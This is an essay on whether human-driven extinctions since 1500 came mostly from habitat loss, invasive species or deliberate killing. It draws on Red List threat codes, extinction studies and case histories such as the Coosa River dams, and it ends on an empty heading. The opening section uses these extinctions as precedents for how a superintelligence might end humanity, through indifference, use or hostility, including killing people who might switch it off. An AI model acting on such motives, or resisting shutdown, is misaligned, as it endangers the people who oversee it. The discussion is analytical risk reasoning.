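# Habitat loss versus deliberate killing as causes of human-driven extinctions

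## The argument from extinct species and how causes of extinction are recorded

People have driven hundreds of species extinct since 1500. Farmers cleared the forests where some of them lived, and engineers flooded river valleys. Hunters killed others for meat, oil, skins and feathers. On islands, rats, cats and pigs that arrived with sailors and settlers ate animals that had never met such predators. Fishing nets and poisons meant for other targets have brought more species close to extinction.

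The same record interests people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence. They worry about what would happen to humans if a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, had goals that nobody could correct. There is no historical case of this, so they look for the nearest precedent and usually choose the extinctions caused by humans, where humans were the more capable party. The lesson they draw is mostly about motive. They argue that people did not hate the species they wiped out but wanted the land or water for something else, and that a superintelligence could end humanity in the same way, much as builders destroy an anthill. This argument rests partly on a claim about how species have died, and whether that claim is true does not depend on one's view of AI.

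If a superintelligence ended humanity, the deaths could fit one of three models. In the indifference model, they would be a side effect of the AI pursuing other goals. In the use model, the AI would kill humans to get something they contain, occupy or supply. In the hostility model, the AI would aim at human deaths, out of hatred or to remove a threat. An AI that killed people because they might switch it off would fit the hostility model even if it felt no emotion. The distinction between indifference and use is finer, and it depends on whether the deaths help the AI get what it wants. A farmer who burns a forest gets the field whether the monkeys die or flee, so their deaths are a side effect, but a whaler has to kill the whale to get its oil, so the whale's death is a means.

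Much writing on extinction divides the causes differently, into habitat loss (the conversion of the land or water a species lives in) and deliberate killing. This division does not match the one between indifference and hostility, because people kill wild animals on purpose for different reasons.

The sei whale, one of the largest whales, is an example of a species killed for use. Commercial whalers devastated it in the 20th century. According to Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, the hunt peaked between the 1950s and the 1970s, when better technology made offshore whaling more efficient, and left about 15,000 mature animals. The whalers had no hostility towards the species and would have benefited from a larger population.

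The Mauritian flying fox, a large fruit bat, is an example of persecution, which means killing animals to get rid of them. Fruit growers on Mauritius blamed the bats for eating their lychees and mangoes, and the government had tens of thousands of them shot to reduce the population. According to Discover Wildlife, the bat was listed as Endangered because of this cull.

People killed both the whale and the bat deliberately, but the whale is a precedent for the use model and the bat for the hostility model. In by-product killing, people kill a species while aiming at something else, as when a porpoise drowns in a net set for fish. This fits the indifference model, even though humans kill the animal, as they did the whale. If hunters turned out to have caused more extinctions than farmers and loggers, the case for the indifference model would be weaker, but the case for the hostility model would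 not necessarily be stronger. Assigning a case to a model requires knowing what people wanted, whether they knew the effect of their actions, what could have stopped the decline before extinction, and why it did or did not.

### The Red List

Most global figures on why species decline come from the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Specialists use common rules to assess each species and assign it a category. IUCN's (2024) guidelines for assessors list nine categories. Seven form a scale: Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. The other two are Data Deficient, for species about which too little is known, and Not Evaluated.

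"Threatened" here covers only species listed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered, so it excludes both Near Threatened and extinct species. A species is listed as Extinct only when exhaustive surveys across its historic range have found no individuals and there is no reasonable doubt that the last one has died. Some species that are probably extinct therefore stay in the Critically Endangered category, with a "Possibly Extinct" tag.

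A species counts as threatened if it meets any one of five criteria:

- a steep fall in numbers
- a small range that is fragmented, shrinking or fluctuating
- a small and declining population
- a very small population or range
- a calculated risk of extinction above a set level

A species can qualify as Vulnerable, for instance, if it has fewer than 10,000 mature individuals, in continuing decline, all in a single subpopulation. IUCN designed the criteria to detect symptoms rather than causes, and assessors may list a species as threatened even when they cannot identify a threat. The criteria also apply when the cause is natural. The Montserrat oriole, a Caribbean songbird, went from Near Threatened to Critically Endangered in 2000 because volcanic eruptions had destroyed two-thirds of its remaining habitat.

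Species can also recover. Widespread hunting had eliminated the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, from the wild by the 1970s, but zoos bred it and conservationists released it, and more than 1,200 mature animals now live in the wild. In December 2026, Nitnaware reported, IUCN moved it from Vulnerable to Near Threatened. On the same day, IUCN moved the sei whale from Endangered to Vulnerable. There are some 45,000 mature sei whales, though the population may still be 50–70% below its 1956 level.

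The register's starting date affects any count of causes. IUCN does not list species known to have died out before 1500, so the record begins at about the time European ships started to cross the oceans. It therefore omits some of the best-known candidates for extinction by hunting, including the mammoths and New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds that the first Polynesian settlers hunted.

The other is coverage, because assessors have reached fewer than one in ten of the roughly two million named species, and those are far from a random sample. The register held 180,090 assessed species in December 2026, of which 50,633, or 28%, were threatened, according to *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* (Nitnaware, 2026). Trees make up more than a quarter of the register, according to *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (Botanic Gardens Conservation International,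 2026). The register includes few fungi. At an earlier update, they made up 1,300 of 169,420 species, or under 1%, according to IUCN NL's *First 1,000 fungi on IUCN Red List reveal growing threats*.

This unevenness matters because the causes of extinction differ between groups. The first comprehensive assessment of freshwater clams, mussels and snails, which covered 5,586 species, was published only in December 2026. Nitnaware reported that about 4% of these species are extinct, compared with 0.4% in other groups of freshwater animals, and that the main threats are pollution and water extraction. Hunting is a minor threat to them, so a register made up mostly of snails will record far less of it than one made up mostly of mammals and birds. This difference can arise simply because specialists finished assessing one group first.

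### Threat codes and what they record about motive

The category shows how close a species is to extinction. Assessors record the reasons using threat codes, which are standard labels from a scheme that IUCN shares with the Conservation Measures Partnership, a group of conservation organisations. Conservation Standards' *Direct Threats Classification (V1.0)*, an early version of the scheme, defines direct threats as the "proximate human activities or processes" that have harmed, are harming or are likely to harm living things. "Proximate" means nearest in the chain of causes, so an assessor records the soya field that replaced the forest, not the demand for soya.

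The scheme has eleven main headings: building, farming, mining, transport, "biological resource use", disturbance, changes to natural systems (such as dams), invasive species, pollution, geological events and climate change. Each heading divides into numbered activities, and many of these divide again. Motive appears only at the third level, if at all. The selection below comes from the full list in the Government of British Columbia's *British Columbia Guide to Recovery Planning for Species at Risk* (2023).

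| Code | Activity | What the third level distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Housing and urban areas | Nothing; there is no third level |
| 2.1 | Crops | Scale: shifting, small-holder, agro-industry, unknown |
| 2.3 | Livestock | Scale: nomadic, small-holder, agro-industry, unknown |
| 5.1 | Hunting and collecting land animals | Motive: intentional use, unintentional effects, persecution/control, unknown |
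| 5.3 | Logging | Intentional use or unintentional effects, each by scale; motive unknown |
| 5.4 | Fishing and harvesting aquatic life | Intentional use or unintentional effects, each by scale; persecution/control; motive unknown |
| 7.2 | Dams and water use | Size of dam; source and use of the water taken |
| 8.1 | Invasive species | Whether the assessor can name the invader |

The codes for hunting and fishing distinguish deliberate from accidental killing, and also the reasons for deliberate killing. A species that people kill for meat gets 5.1.1, one that dies in traps set for something else gets 5.1.2, and one that farmers shoot as a pest gets 5.1.3. For farming, an assessor can record only the size of the farms, and for housing, not even the size of the development.

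The headings for farming, building and dams have no sub-code for destroying habitat in order to get rid of a species, presumably because the scheme's designers thought people don't usually do so. That is mostly a fair assumption, but there are exceptions. Colonial governments in Africa, for example, cleared bush to deprive the tsetse fly, which carries sleeping sickness, of shade. When habitat loss is recorded as a side effect, this is inferred from the kind of activity, and no assessor has looked into the intent.

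The codes also don't record whether people knew they were killing a species. "Unintentional effects" means that the assessed species was not the target, so a crew that has pulled up drowned turtles every week for ten years gets the same code as a crew that has never seen one.

Logging is the most troublesome entry because it is grouped with hunting and fishing under "biological resource use". That is reasonable for a rosewood tree, which the logger wants and takes, but for a woodpecker that nested in the tree, logging is habitat loss. The sub-codes separate the two cases, but published summaries often give only a total for the whole heading, sometimes under the name "overexploitation" (strictly, taking animals or plants from the wild faster than they can replace themselves). That total is therefore not a count of species that people kill on purpose. It also omits some killing, since deaths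 on roads are recorded under transport, deaths from pesticides and entangling rubbish under pollution, and birds eaten by settlers' cats under invasive species.

### Several causes for one species

An assessor may give a species a code for each of its threats, and most species have several. For example, a hypothetical wild pig lives only in the forest of one island. The forest once had room for 10,000 pigs, but small farmers have cleared four-fifths of it, leaving room for 2,000. Villagers kill 180 pigs a year for meat, and farmers shoot another 60 that they find in their fields. The pig gets three codes: 2.1.2 for small-holder farming, 5.1.1 for intentional use and 5.1.3 for persecution.

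If the population can grow by at most a tenth each year, the 2,000 pigs add 200, people kill 240, and the population shrinks by 40. That leaves fewer pigs to breed the next year, so if people keep killing 240 a year, the loss grows each year and the last pig dies in the nineteenth year.

The pig would have survived if any one of the three causes had been absent. With the whole forest standing, 10,000 pigs could replace up to 1,000 a year, so a kill of 240 would do no lasting harm. Without the hunt for meat, the farmers' kill of 60 would be well below the 200 that the herd can add. If the farmers did not kill any, the villagers' 180 would also be below 200, though only just. In that sense, each of the three was a cause of the extinction, and none was the only cause. This makes the comparison with AI awkward, because the same extinction is evidence of indifference, of use and of hostility.

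The percentages can also add up to more than 100%, because one species can have several codes. Suppose a register holds just two species, the pig and a frog threatened only by farming. Farming affects 100% of the species, hunting for meat 50% and persecution 50%, which makes 200%. The shares always add up to the average number of codes per species times 100%, and the average here is two. If the register's keeper reports only the main headings, the pig's two kinds of killing merge into one entry, the total drops to 150%, and readers can no longer tell use from persecution.

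Real registers also list many species under more than one cause. *Biodiversity*, a 2016 *Nature* article by Maxwell and colleagues, analysed 8,688 Red List species and found that more than 80% faced more than one major threat. Even if each of those species had exactly two threats and every other species had one, the percentages of species affected by each threat would add up to more than 180%. One cause can therefore affect 60% of species while another affects 70%, and neither figure measures how many species that cause would have driven extinct alone.

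Assessors can also rank the threats. In the Government of British Columbia's version, they estimate a threat's scope, which is the share of the population it will reach within ten years, and its severity, which is how far it will reduce that part of the population over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A table combines the two into an impact from low to very high. This is much better than a list of codes, but only present and future threats enter the score, so the highest-ranked threat may differ from the one that caused the species' decline. If the farmers on the pig's island had finished their clearing a generation ago, an assessor could note it, but the impact score would include only the hunters and the farmers' guns, not the loss of four-fifths of the forest.

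## Causes of recorded extinctions since 1500 and of present threats

Invasive species are the most common recorded cause of extinction since 1500, ahead of habitat loss and hunting, at least among the animals that specialists know best. An invasive species is one that people have moved outside its native range and that harms the species there. Among living species that are threatened, invasive species are only the fourth most common threat, far behind farming. This matters for the argument about AI because the claim that humans destroy other species by taking their land describes present threats better than past extinctions.

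Smith compared the two lists for IUCN in *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species* (2020), using Red List data from 2016. Smith included only groups in which assessors had covered every species, such as mammals, birds, amphibians, sharks, reef-building corals and conifers. In other groups, specialists have often started with the species they were worried about, or with a single region, which would skew the percentages. The selected groups contained 33,115 species, of which 291 were Extinct or Extinct in the Wild and 6,657 were threatened. Many species have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

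| Recorded cause | Share of 291 extinct species | Share of 6,657 threatened species |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | 56.7% | 25.5% |
| Biological resource use (hunting, fishing, collecting, logging) | 46.4% | 68.5% |
| Agriculture and aquaculture | 22.0% | 63.5% |
| Changes to natural systems, such as dams | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Climate change and severe weather | 6.2% | 19.5% |
| Housing and commercial building | 5.5% | 34.9% |
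| Pollution | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| Disturbance by people | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| Transport | 0.3% | 12.9% |
| Energy and mining | 0.3% | 11.3% |

Every row except the first has a higher figure in the right-hand column, which may partly reflect poorer records for extinct species. Smith's main headings add up to an average of 1.6 causes per extinct species and 3.0 per threatened species. A bird that died out on a remote island in 1850 may be known only from a few skins and a sailor's description, so an assessor can't list all the threats that would be recorded for a living bird. The extinct species may also have faced fewer threats, since rats from a single ship could be enough to wipe out a species.

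Invasive species account for 36% of all recorded causes among extinct species and 9% among threatened species, while agriculture rises from 14% to 21%. Biological resource use, which includes hunting, fishing and logging, declines modestly from 30% to 23%. Without measuring each cause as a share of all recorded causes, biological resource use appears to surge, but the shift from invasive species to farming is still present.

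The threatened column is also distorted because assessors gave all the reef-building corals the same six potential threats, including overfishing and an invasive predator, the crown-of-thorns starfish. Smith warns that this probably exaggerates the threat from invasive species at sea.

The extinct column also omits many species. Assessors had not finished evaluating most snails, freshwater fish or flowering plants by 2016, so Smith left them out. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found 989 extinct species in a later copy of the register. Snails and slugs made up 28% of them, vascular plants 17% and ray-finned fishes 10%. More than half of the known extinctions are therefore in groups that are barely represented in the table above.

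### Extinctions on islands and in fresh water

In a second study, *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, Saban and Wiens (2025) analysed 912 plant and animal species that had died out in the past 500 years. Nearly two-thirds of them lived only on islands, according to the environmental news site Mongabay, and Hawaii accounted for almost a quarter of those. Of the species lost from continents, three-quarters lived in rivers and lakes.

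These proportions imply that few of the 912 extinct species lived on dry land on the continents. The Arizona Daily Star reports that 65% were island species, which is about 590 and leaves about 320 others. If three-quarters of those others lived in fresh water, only about 80 remain, a few of them marine and the rest from the continents' forests, grasslands and deserts. Yet Wiens and Saban say that about 80% of plant and animal species live on the mainland.

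Saban and Wiens found that invasive species were the most frequent cause of extinction on islands and habitat loss the most important one on continents. *Extinctions and Optimism* (Anthony, 2025) attributes more than two-thirds of all the extinctions to these two causes. That would leave less than a third for exploitation, pollution and everything else, whereas resource use alone contributed to 46% of the extinctions in Smith's table. The figures can both be right, because Smith counted a species under every cause it had, and because Smith's extinct species were mostly birds and mammals, which people hunt, while the larger set includes hundreds of snails and plants, few of which anybody hunted.

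The mix of causes also changed over the five centuries. Mongabay reports that extinctions from habitat loss have increased significantly, while those from overharvesting and invasive species have declined. Mongabay also lists climate change among the growing causes, but Stolte (2025), covering the same study for the researchers' university in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that they found no evidence of increasing extinction from climate change in the past 200 years.

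The island pattern is even stronger for genera. A genus is the level of classification above the species, and its loss can remove a more distinct line of evolution. Wiens and Saban counted 102 genera that have died out since 1500, and 76% of them lived only on islands, including 32 of the 37 bird genera. Most of the others were freshwater animals, including all four lost genera of ray-finned fish.

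In *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 236 island-only land vertebrate species that have died out since 1500, and 72 that were not confined to islands. The extinction rate was about ten times higher for island-only species, at 3.1% against 0.3% for the rest. Among living species the ratio is much smaller, with 34% of island-only species threatened against 19% of the rest. Because far more species live on continents, these percentages imply about 4,700 threatened species that are not confined to islands and 2,574 that are. Island-only species account for about three-quarters of the extinctions but a little over a third of the species now at risk.

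This pattern does not hold for every group. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between island amphibians and other amphibians. They also found that invasive species were an unusually common cause of extinction among continental mammals. This is probably due to Australia, where introduced foxes and cats wiped out many small native mammals.

### Why past and present causes differ

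Island species were unusually easy to kill. Many had evolved without predators and had lost their defences, and they bred slowly and had nowhere else to live. When rats reached such an island, only the species that could survive alongside them remained, so this can happen only once on each island. The loss of genera peaked between the 1870s and the 1900s and has slowed since, and Wiens and Saban suggest that this is partly because the most vulnerable had already gone. Matthews (2026) points out in *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity* that the losses on islands also began long before 1500.

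Continental species tend to decline more slowly than island species because their ranges are larger. Suppose a forest bird has a range of 500,000 square kilometres, and farmers clear 2% of what remains every year. After a century the bird still has about 66,000 square kilometres, more than the total area of many islands. It could be classed as threatened for decades without going extinct. Even after the clearing stops, the last small populations can take a long time to die out. Habitat loss can therefore be the greatest present threat and still have caused few continental extinctions so far.

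Conservation has also reduced the number of extinctions. Mongabay cites a review by Langhammer and colleagues of 665 conservation trials, two-thirds of which improved the state of biodiversity or slowed its decline. The largest measurable benefits came from programmes on islands, where removing invasive animals has rescued many species. So extinctions from invasive species may have fallen partly because people learned to remove rats, and not only because rats had already wiped out the most vulnerable species. These explanations are hard to separate because both would produce the same drop in recorded extinctions.

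Some extinctions have gone unrecorded. *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* (Sayer, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) assessed 23,496 fishes, dragonflies, damselflies, crabs, crayfishes and shrimps, and found 89 recorded extinctions. Another 187 species are tagged as possibly extinct, either altogether or in the wild. If most of those are gone, the true total is about three times the recorded one. Snails are a useful check because they leave shells behind. According to *Extinction accounts*, studies of shell collections have identified at least twice as many probable mollusc extinctions as the Red List.

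Because extinctions are recorded only after exhaustive surveys, the delay could make them appear to decline in recent decades. Wiens and Saban tested this by adding 37 "possibly extinct" genera, whose losses peaked later, in the 1960s. With both lists combined, the worst decades were still the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, and the island share fell only from 76% to 70%. The island pattern and the early peak are therefore fairly secure for assessed genera. The evidence is much weaker for insects, which make up about half of all known species, because only 2,532 of their 89,311 genera have been assessed.

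### The dispute over extrapolating from past extinctions

Biologists disagree about what these losses imply for the future. Some believe that a sixth mass extinction has begun. A mass extinction is usually defined as the loss of at least 75% of species in a geologically short time. Ceballos and Ehrlich argued that genera of land vertebrates are disappearing at a rapidly accelerating rate and that this could lead to the collapse of civilisation. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* also reports that extinction rates are accelerating. It lists 711 vertebrates, almost 600 invertebrates and a similar number of plants as known or presumed extinct since 1500, but describes the true losses of invertebrates and plants as far higher.

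Wiens and Saban object that Ceballos and Ehrlich measured acceleration by plotting the running total of lost genera by century. A running total keeps rising even when losses are slowing. If ten genera die out in one decade, eight in the next and six in the one after, the total climbs from 10 to 18 to 24. When Wiens and Saban counted the losses in each decade instead, they found a significant decline after the peak around 1900. They also object that most of the lost genera lived on islands and died out long ago, often because of invasive species, so their extinctions are weak evidence about mainland species that are losing habitat.

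The larger study of 912 species supports this second point. Saban and Wiens found that past extinctions in a group did not strongly predict how many of its species are in danger now.

Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine, whose work Wiens and Saban had cited, replied to an earlier opinion piece by the pair. According to the Arizona Daily Star, they objected mainly that Wiens and Saban had divided the known extinctions by the estimated number of all identified species, which treats every unassessed species as if it were alive. Cowie prefers to divide by the number assessed. Specialists have evaluated roughly 6,000 mollusc species, of which about 300, or 5%, are known to be extinct. Tens of thousands more have never been assessed.

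The choice of denominator makes a large difference. Wiens and Saban list 13 extinct genera of molluscs, which is 0.77% of the 1,698 assessed genera but only 0.08% of all 16,298. Dividing by all species assumes that no unassessed species has died out, which is certainly false, but dividing by assessed species assumes that extinction doesn't affect which species get assessed, which is also doubtful. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera in which the only assessed species was extinct, although other species in the same genus were alive. In their study of genera, they used the assessed total, as Cowie recommends, and still found losses below 2% in every large group, so his objection is stronger against the opinion piece than against the later work.

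The argument is partly political. Cowie told the newspaper that playing down the problem helps those who want to dismantle the US Endangered Species Act. Saban and Wiens say that there is a crisis and that keeping losses below 75% of species is too timid a goal. They do not seem to have softened their view of their opponents, judging by the title *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (Wiens and Saban 2025).

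The two sides disagree less about the causes of extinction than this suggests. Cowie argues that Saban and Wiens undercount and undervalue the loss of island species. If he is right and many more island snails have died out unnoticed, the causes of past extinctions probably differ even more from present threats. Comparisons with the distant past are less certain still. The University of York, summarising work by Hatfield and colleagues, describes them as always highly uncertain because people know of only a fraction of the species that have ever lived.

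### How the ranking depends on what is counted

Even researchers who use the same register rank the causes differently. Bellard and colleagues (2016) examined extinctions since 1500 among plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. Invasive species were the second most common cause across all five groups combined, but the most common in three of the groups and among vertebrates overall. Their rank therefore depends on whether the list includes plants.

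The widely repeated claim that invasive species are the main cause of extinctions comes from a later analysis by Blackburn and colleagues. According to The Wildlife Society's *Invasives are the primary cause of global extinctions in past five centuries*, the researchers had expected habitat destruction to come first. They found that introduced species had contributed to 300 extinctions and were the only recorded cause in 42% of these. Smith found that invasive species were the only recorded cause of 16% of all extinctions, or about 28% of those in which they played a part. The difference between 28% and 42% may come from the wider range of species in the later study. In both analyses, extinctions with one recorded cause may have had others, since old records often mention just one.

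Blackburn and colleagues also found that alien species were more than 12 times as likely as native species to appear as a cause of extinction. This finding counters the claim that a species' origin doesn't matter, but it does not show that invasive species did more damage than farming.

Other causes rank first in studies of living species. Maxwell and colleagues ranked overexploitation ahead of agriculture among the threats to 8,688 species, most of which faced several threats at once. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (2026) covers populations rather than whole species. Its data are 3,129 populations of 1,281 vertebrate species from the database behind the Living Planet Index, a measure of change in animal numbers. Exploitation affects 30.6% of these populations, habitat loss 27.2%, and invasive species, the leading cause of past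 vertebrate extinctions, only 5.7%.

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, used a different method. They screened 45,162 studies and kept 163 that had compared the effects of at least two of five causes. This avoids the common error of judging a cause more harmful because more researchers have studied it. They then split each study into comparisons between pairs of causes, and ranked the causes by how consistently each one had a larger effect than the others.

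Change in land and sea use, which is mostly habitat loss, ranked first and direct exploitation second, but the difference was far from statistically significant, so the two are best treated as tied. On land, habitat change was clearly ahead. At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second, which makes sense because people fish the open ocean but don't convert it to farmland. Invasive species ranked well below both habitat change and exploitation overall. Nearly 30% of the paired comparisons went against the general order, so the global ranking is a poor guide to any one place.

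This ranking and Smith's list of extinctions cover different periods and different kinds of loss. Most of the studies that Jaureguiberry and colleagues used covered only the period since 1970. They measured changes such as falling numbers and shifts in which species live together, and few of those changes end in extinction. A cause that reduces the numbers of thousands of common species will rank high here but may never be listed as a cause of extinction. Rats on a small island can wipe out a species while hardly changing the global number of animals.

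Threats rank differently in fresh water. Among the threatened freshwater species that Sayer and colleagues assessed, pollution affects 54%, dams and water extraction 39%, agriculture 37%, and invasive species and disease 28%. Overharvesting is not among these leading threats, but it contributed to past extinctions.

### Sorting the causes by motive

None of these rankings distinguishes harm caused by indifference from harm caused by use or hostility, but the headings allow a rough estimate. Farming, building, dams and pollution nearly always harm wild species as a side effect. Most harm from invasive species is also unintended. Sailors, for example, carried rats to islands by accident. Deliberate killing belongs mainly under biological resource use, which makes up 30% of the recorded causes for Smith's extinct species and 23% for the threatened ones. These figures are close to upper limits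 for deliberate killing, because the heading also covers accidental catches and logging.

Logging makes up a large part of this category, at least for living animals. Sayer and colleagues report that it affects 49% of threatened tetrapods (amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals). Jaureguiberry and colleagues also count logging as direct exploitation, along with fishing, hunting and the wildlife trade.

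Marsh and colleagues come closer to counting species by the motive behind the threat. They used the Red List's information on how people use wild species, and found that intentional use raises the risk of extinction for 28–29% of threatened or Near Threatened species. That is less than half of the 68.5% that Smith found under the whole heading, although the two sets of species are not identical. Intentional use includes collecting plants as well as killing animals.

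More than a quarter is too large a share to treat as an exception, and these species fit the use model. The share was probably higher in the past, because extinctions from overharvesting have declined. Zhang and colleagues associate past island extinctions mainly with invasive species and overexploitation together. Wiens and Saban consider overexploitation and habitat loss at least as important as invasive species on the mainland. A history of extinction that mentions only land clearance therefore leaves out a good deal of killing for use, as well as invasive species, a side effect that was more common than clearance among the best-studied animals.

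Persecution is much harder to count. It has its own code, but Smith's table breaks down only the heading for invasive species, so it includes persecution in the 135 extinct and 4,558 threatened species under biological resource use. Marsh and colleagues counted use, a different motive. The published totals therefore contain no useful figure for the hostility model, and the evidence for it comes from individual cases.

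The best-known case is the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator. Tasmanian sheep farmers blamed it for their losses, and the colony's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 animals between 1888 and 1909. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936. Settlers on the Falkland Islands poisoned the native wolf to protect their sheep, and it was extinct by 1876, four decades after Charles Darwin had predicted its extinction. In the United States, farmers shot Carolina parakeets that raided their orchards, and the last captive bird died in 1918. All three species also faced other pressures. Fur traders hunted the wolf, trappers sold the parakeets as pets and for their feathers, and the thylacine lost habitat to sheep farms.

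## Species lost to dams and forest clearance

The damming of the Coosa River in Alabama is one of the worst known cases of people wiping out species they wanted nothing from. The river runs 430 kilometres south from Rome, Georgia, and once crossed a long series of shoals, where shallow, fast water flowed over rock. Many kinds of snail and mussel lived only on these shoals. Between 1914 and 1966, engineers completed six large dams along the Alabama part of the river, according to Hershler, Pierson and Krotzer's *Rediscovery of Tulotoma magnifica (Conrad)* (1990). The federal government and the Alabama Power Company wanted electricity, flood control and a channel for boats, and the snails hindered none of these. The case resembles the physicist Stephen Hawking's image of a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill.

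### What the Coosa dams destroyed

Most counts of the losses cover the whole Mobile River Basin, which includes the Coosa. In *Conservation Genetics of a Critically Endangered Limpet Genus*, Ó Foighil, Li and colleagues (2011) put the number of mollusc species found only in this basin at 139. They estimate that 47 of these, 37 snails and 10 mussels, died out in the 20th century as industry spread and engineers built 36 major dams and locks. These losses make up a third of the world's known freshwater mollusc extinctions.

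Extinction figures for the Coosa alone conflict. Alabama Heritage's *Tulotoma* reports that 52 of at least 82 snail species are presumed extinct, while American Rivers' *Federal Court Tosses Dam License in Favor of Better Protections* reports more than 30 extinctions among freshwater species of all kinds. Those 52 snail species can't all be extinct if the whole basin lost 37, so Alabama Heritage may have used a longer list of species or included some that survive in other rivers.

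The lists are uncertain partly because early naturalists named many snails from their shells alone. FWGNA (2018), a blog on North American freshwater snails, compares two lost Coosa snails from different genera and notes that both shells have the same fine, closely packed spiral cords. If the two were forms of one species, the dams wiped out one species there, not two. Some molluscs declared extinct have also been found alive. Biologists formally declared the limpet *Rhodacmea filosa* and the snail *Leptoxis compacta* extinct in 2000. Ó Foighil's team then confirmed that the limpet was living in Choccolocco Creek, a tributary of the Coosa, and *Rediscovery of Leptoxis compacta (Anthony, 1854)* describes the snail's return. Removing both from the list of 47 leaves 45.

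The dams killed these animals by changing the water. Shoal snails breathe through gills and graze on the thin layer of plant life on rocks, so they need oxygen, light and clean stone. Behind a dam the current slows, and the water becomes deep, cold and often short of oxygen. Silt that the current used to carry away settles on the rocks and smothers the snails' food. By 1944 the snail specialist Calvin Goodrich, quoted by Hershler and colleagues, was describing miles of drowned reefs and "silt-accumulating lakes" where there had been rapids. He also found that soil from farm fields had clouded stretches further upstream, even in a dry August. Farming also did some of the damage, as did pollution from mines and towns.

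Mussels were also vulnerable because they need fish to reproduce. According to Scientific American, their larvae clamp on to a fish's gills, feed on its blood and drop to the riverbed once they have matured. A dam that blocks the fish can stop the mussels from breeding even where the riverbed is still suitable. According to *Status and conservation of the fish fauna of the Alabama River system* (2005), 16 reservoirs cover 44% of the length of the main rivers in this system, which includes the Coosa, and migratory fish have declined steeply. Adult mussels can live for decades, so a bed that has lost its fish may look healthy long after young mussels have stopped settling there.

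### Whether anyone weighed the loss

A few specialists expected extinctions before the first large dam was finished. In 1913 Herbert Smith, curator of the Alabama Geological Survey's museum, brought back about 25,000 shells from the Coosa. He had worked mainly at Weduska Shoals, which a nearly completed dam was about to cover with six metres of water. A notice of the expedition that year warned that some of the species probably lived nowhere else and were likely to die out. Smith wanted to collect specimens while they could still be reached, not to stop the dam.

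Few other people at the time would have seen the loss of some snails as a reason not to build the dams. The dams would bring electricity and industry to a poor rural region, and the law did not yet require builders to consider what lived in the river. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973, after the last of the six dams was complete.

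The owners and regulators had much better information when the licences came up for renewal. According to *American Rivers v. FERC* (Millett and Sentelle, 2018), a federal appeals court judgment, the US Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledged in 2012 that the dams had probably contributed to the extinction of several species, but concluded that the renewal "cannot take into account the historic impacts of these actions". The Service also predicted that continued operation could harm or kill up to 100% of the tulotoma snails, painted rocksnails and southern clubshell mussels in one section of the river, yet found that no listed species was in jeopardy.

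The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses dams, relied on this opinion and granted Alabama Power a new 30-year licence in 2013. The licence required a minimum level of oxygen in the water at all times. After the company objected, the Commission limited the requirement to periods when the turbines were running, generally less than 20% of the year. Conservation groups sued, and in 2018 the court threw out the licence, partly because the Service had not explained how killing every animal in a section could leave a species out of danger.

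The builders in 1914 may not have known about the snails, but the regulators in 2013 did. The indifference model fits both cases because it requires only that the deaths were a side effect, whether or not anyone foresaw them. The regulators did not give the harm any weight until a law and a lawsuit forced them to.

### Two birds of Brazil's Atlantic Forest

The Atlantic Forest once covered much of Brazil's eastern coast. In the north-eastern states of Alagoas and Pernambuco, loggers, sugar planters and ranchers have reduced it to small, isolated fragments. Two brown birds of the ovenbird family, the Alagoas foliage-gleaner and the cryptic treehunter, lived in these fragments and are now extinct.

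The foliage-gleaner and the treehunter looked so alike that ornithologists took them for one species for nearly three decades. They described the foliage-gleaner in 1983, and a collector took a specimen of the treehunter in 1986 without recognising it as a new species. According to Mongabay's *Newly discovered Brazilian bird may number fewer than 10 individuals* (2015), Juan Mazar Barnett later found birds in Pernambuco that matched the original description of the foliage-gleaner in looks and voice. He and Dante Buzzetti concluded that the birds recorded at Murici, in Alagoas, belonged to a second species, with a jet-black crown and an orange-rufous tail. They named it in 2014. According to BirdLife International records, nobody had seen a treehunter for seven years by then.

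The treehunter was last recorded in 2007 and the foliage-gleaner in 2011. In an analysis published in 2018, Stuart Butchart of BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, and his colleagues judged both species extinct, as The Guardian (2018) reported. They used a new method to estimate the probability that a species still survives. The evidence for the foliage-gleaner is fairly strong. BirdLife International's *Alagoas Foliage-gleaner Philydor novaesi* notes that professional ornithologists had searched suitable habitat in a region where many observers would have noticed the bird.

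Little forest was left to search. The reserve at Murici covers 6,116 hectares, according to *The Alagoas Antwren Myrmotherula snowi is in imminent danger of extinction*. The government has not fully implemented the reserve, and the land is still privately owned. Focusing on Wildlife reports that between 2001 and 2012, Alagoas lost more than 62,000 hectares of tree cover, ten times the area of the reserve, and Pernambuco lost more than 146,000. These totals cover whole states and can include plantations, so not all of the loss was Atlantic Forest.

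BirdLife International attributes the treehunter's decline largely to logging and the conversion of forest to sugarcane and pasture. The people who cleared the forest wanted timber and land, and had no use for either bird. Ornithologists knew how rare the foliage-gleaner was. BirdForum's *Alagoas Foliage-gleaner (Philydor novaesi)*, written when the species was still thought to survive, estimates 50–250 birds and warns that it will die out very shortly without urgent action. Planters and ranchers are much less likely to have known they were destroying the treehunter, since even specialists had not recognised it. The scientists who named it also called for urgent action, but probably too late.

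### The species–area relation

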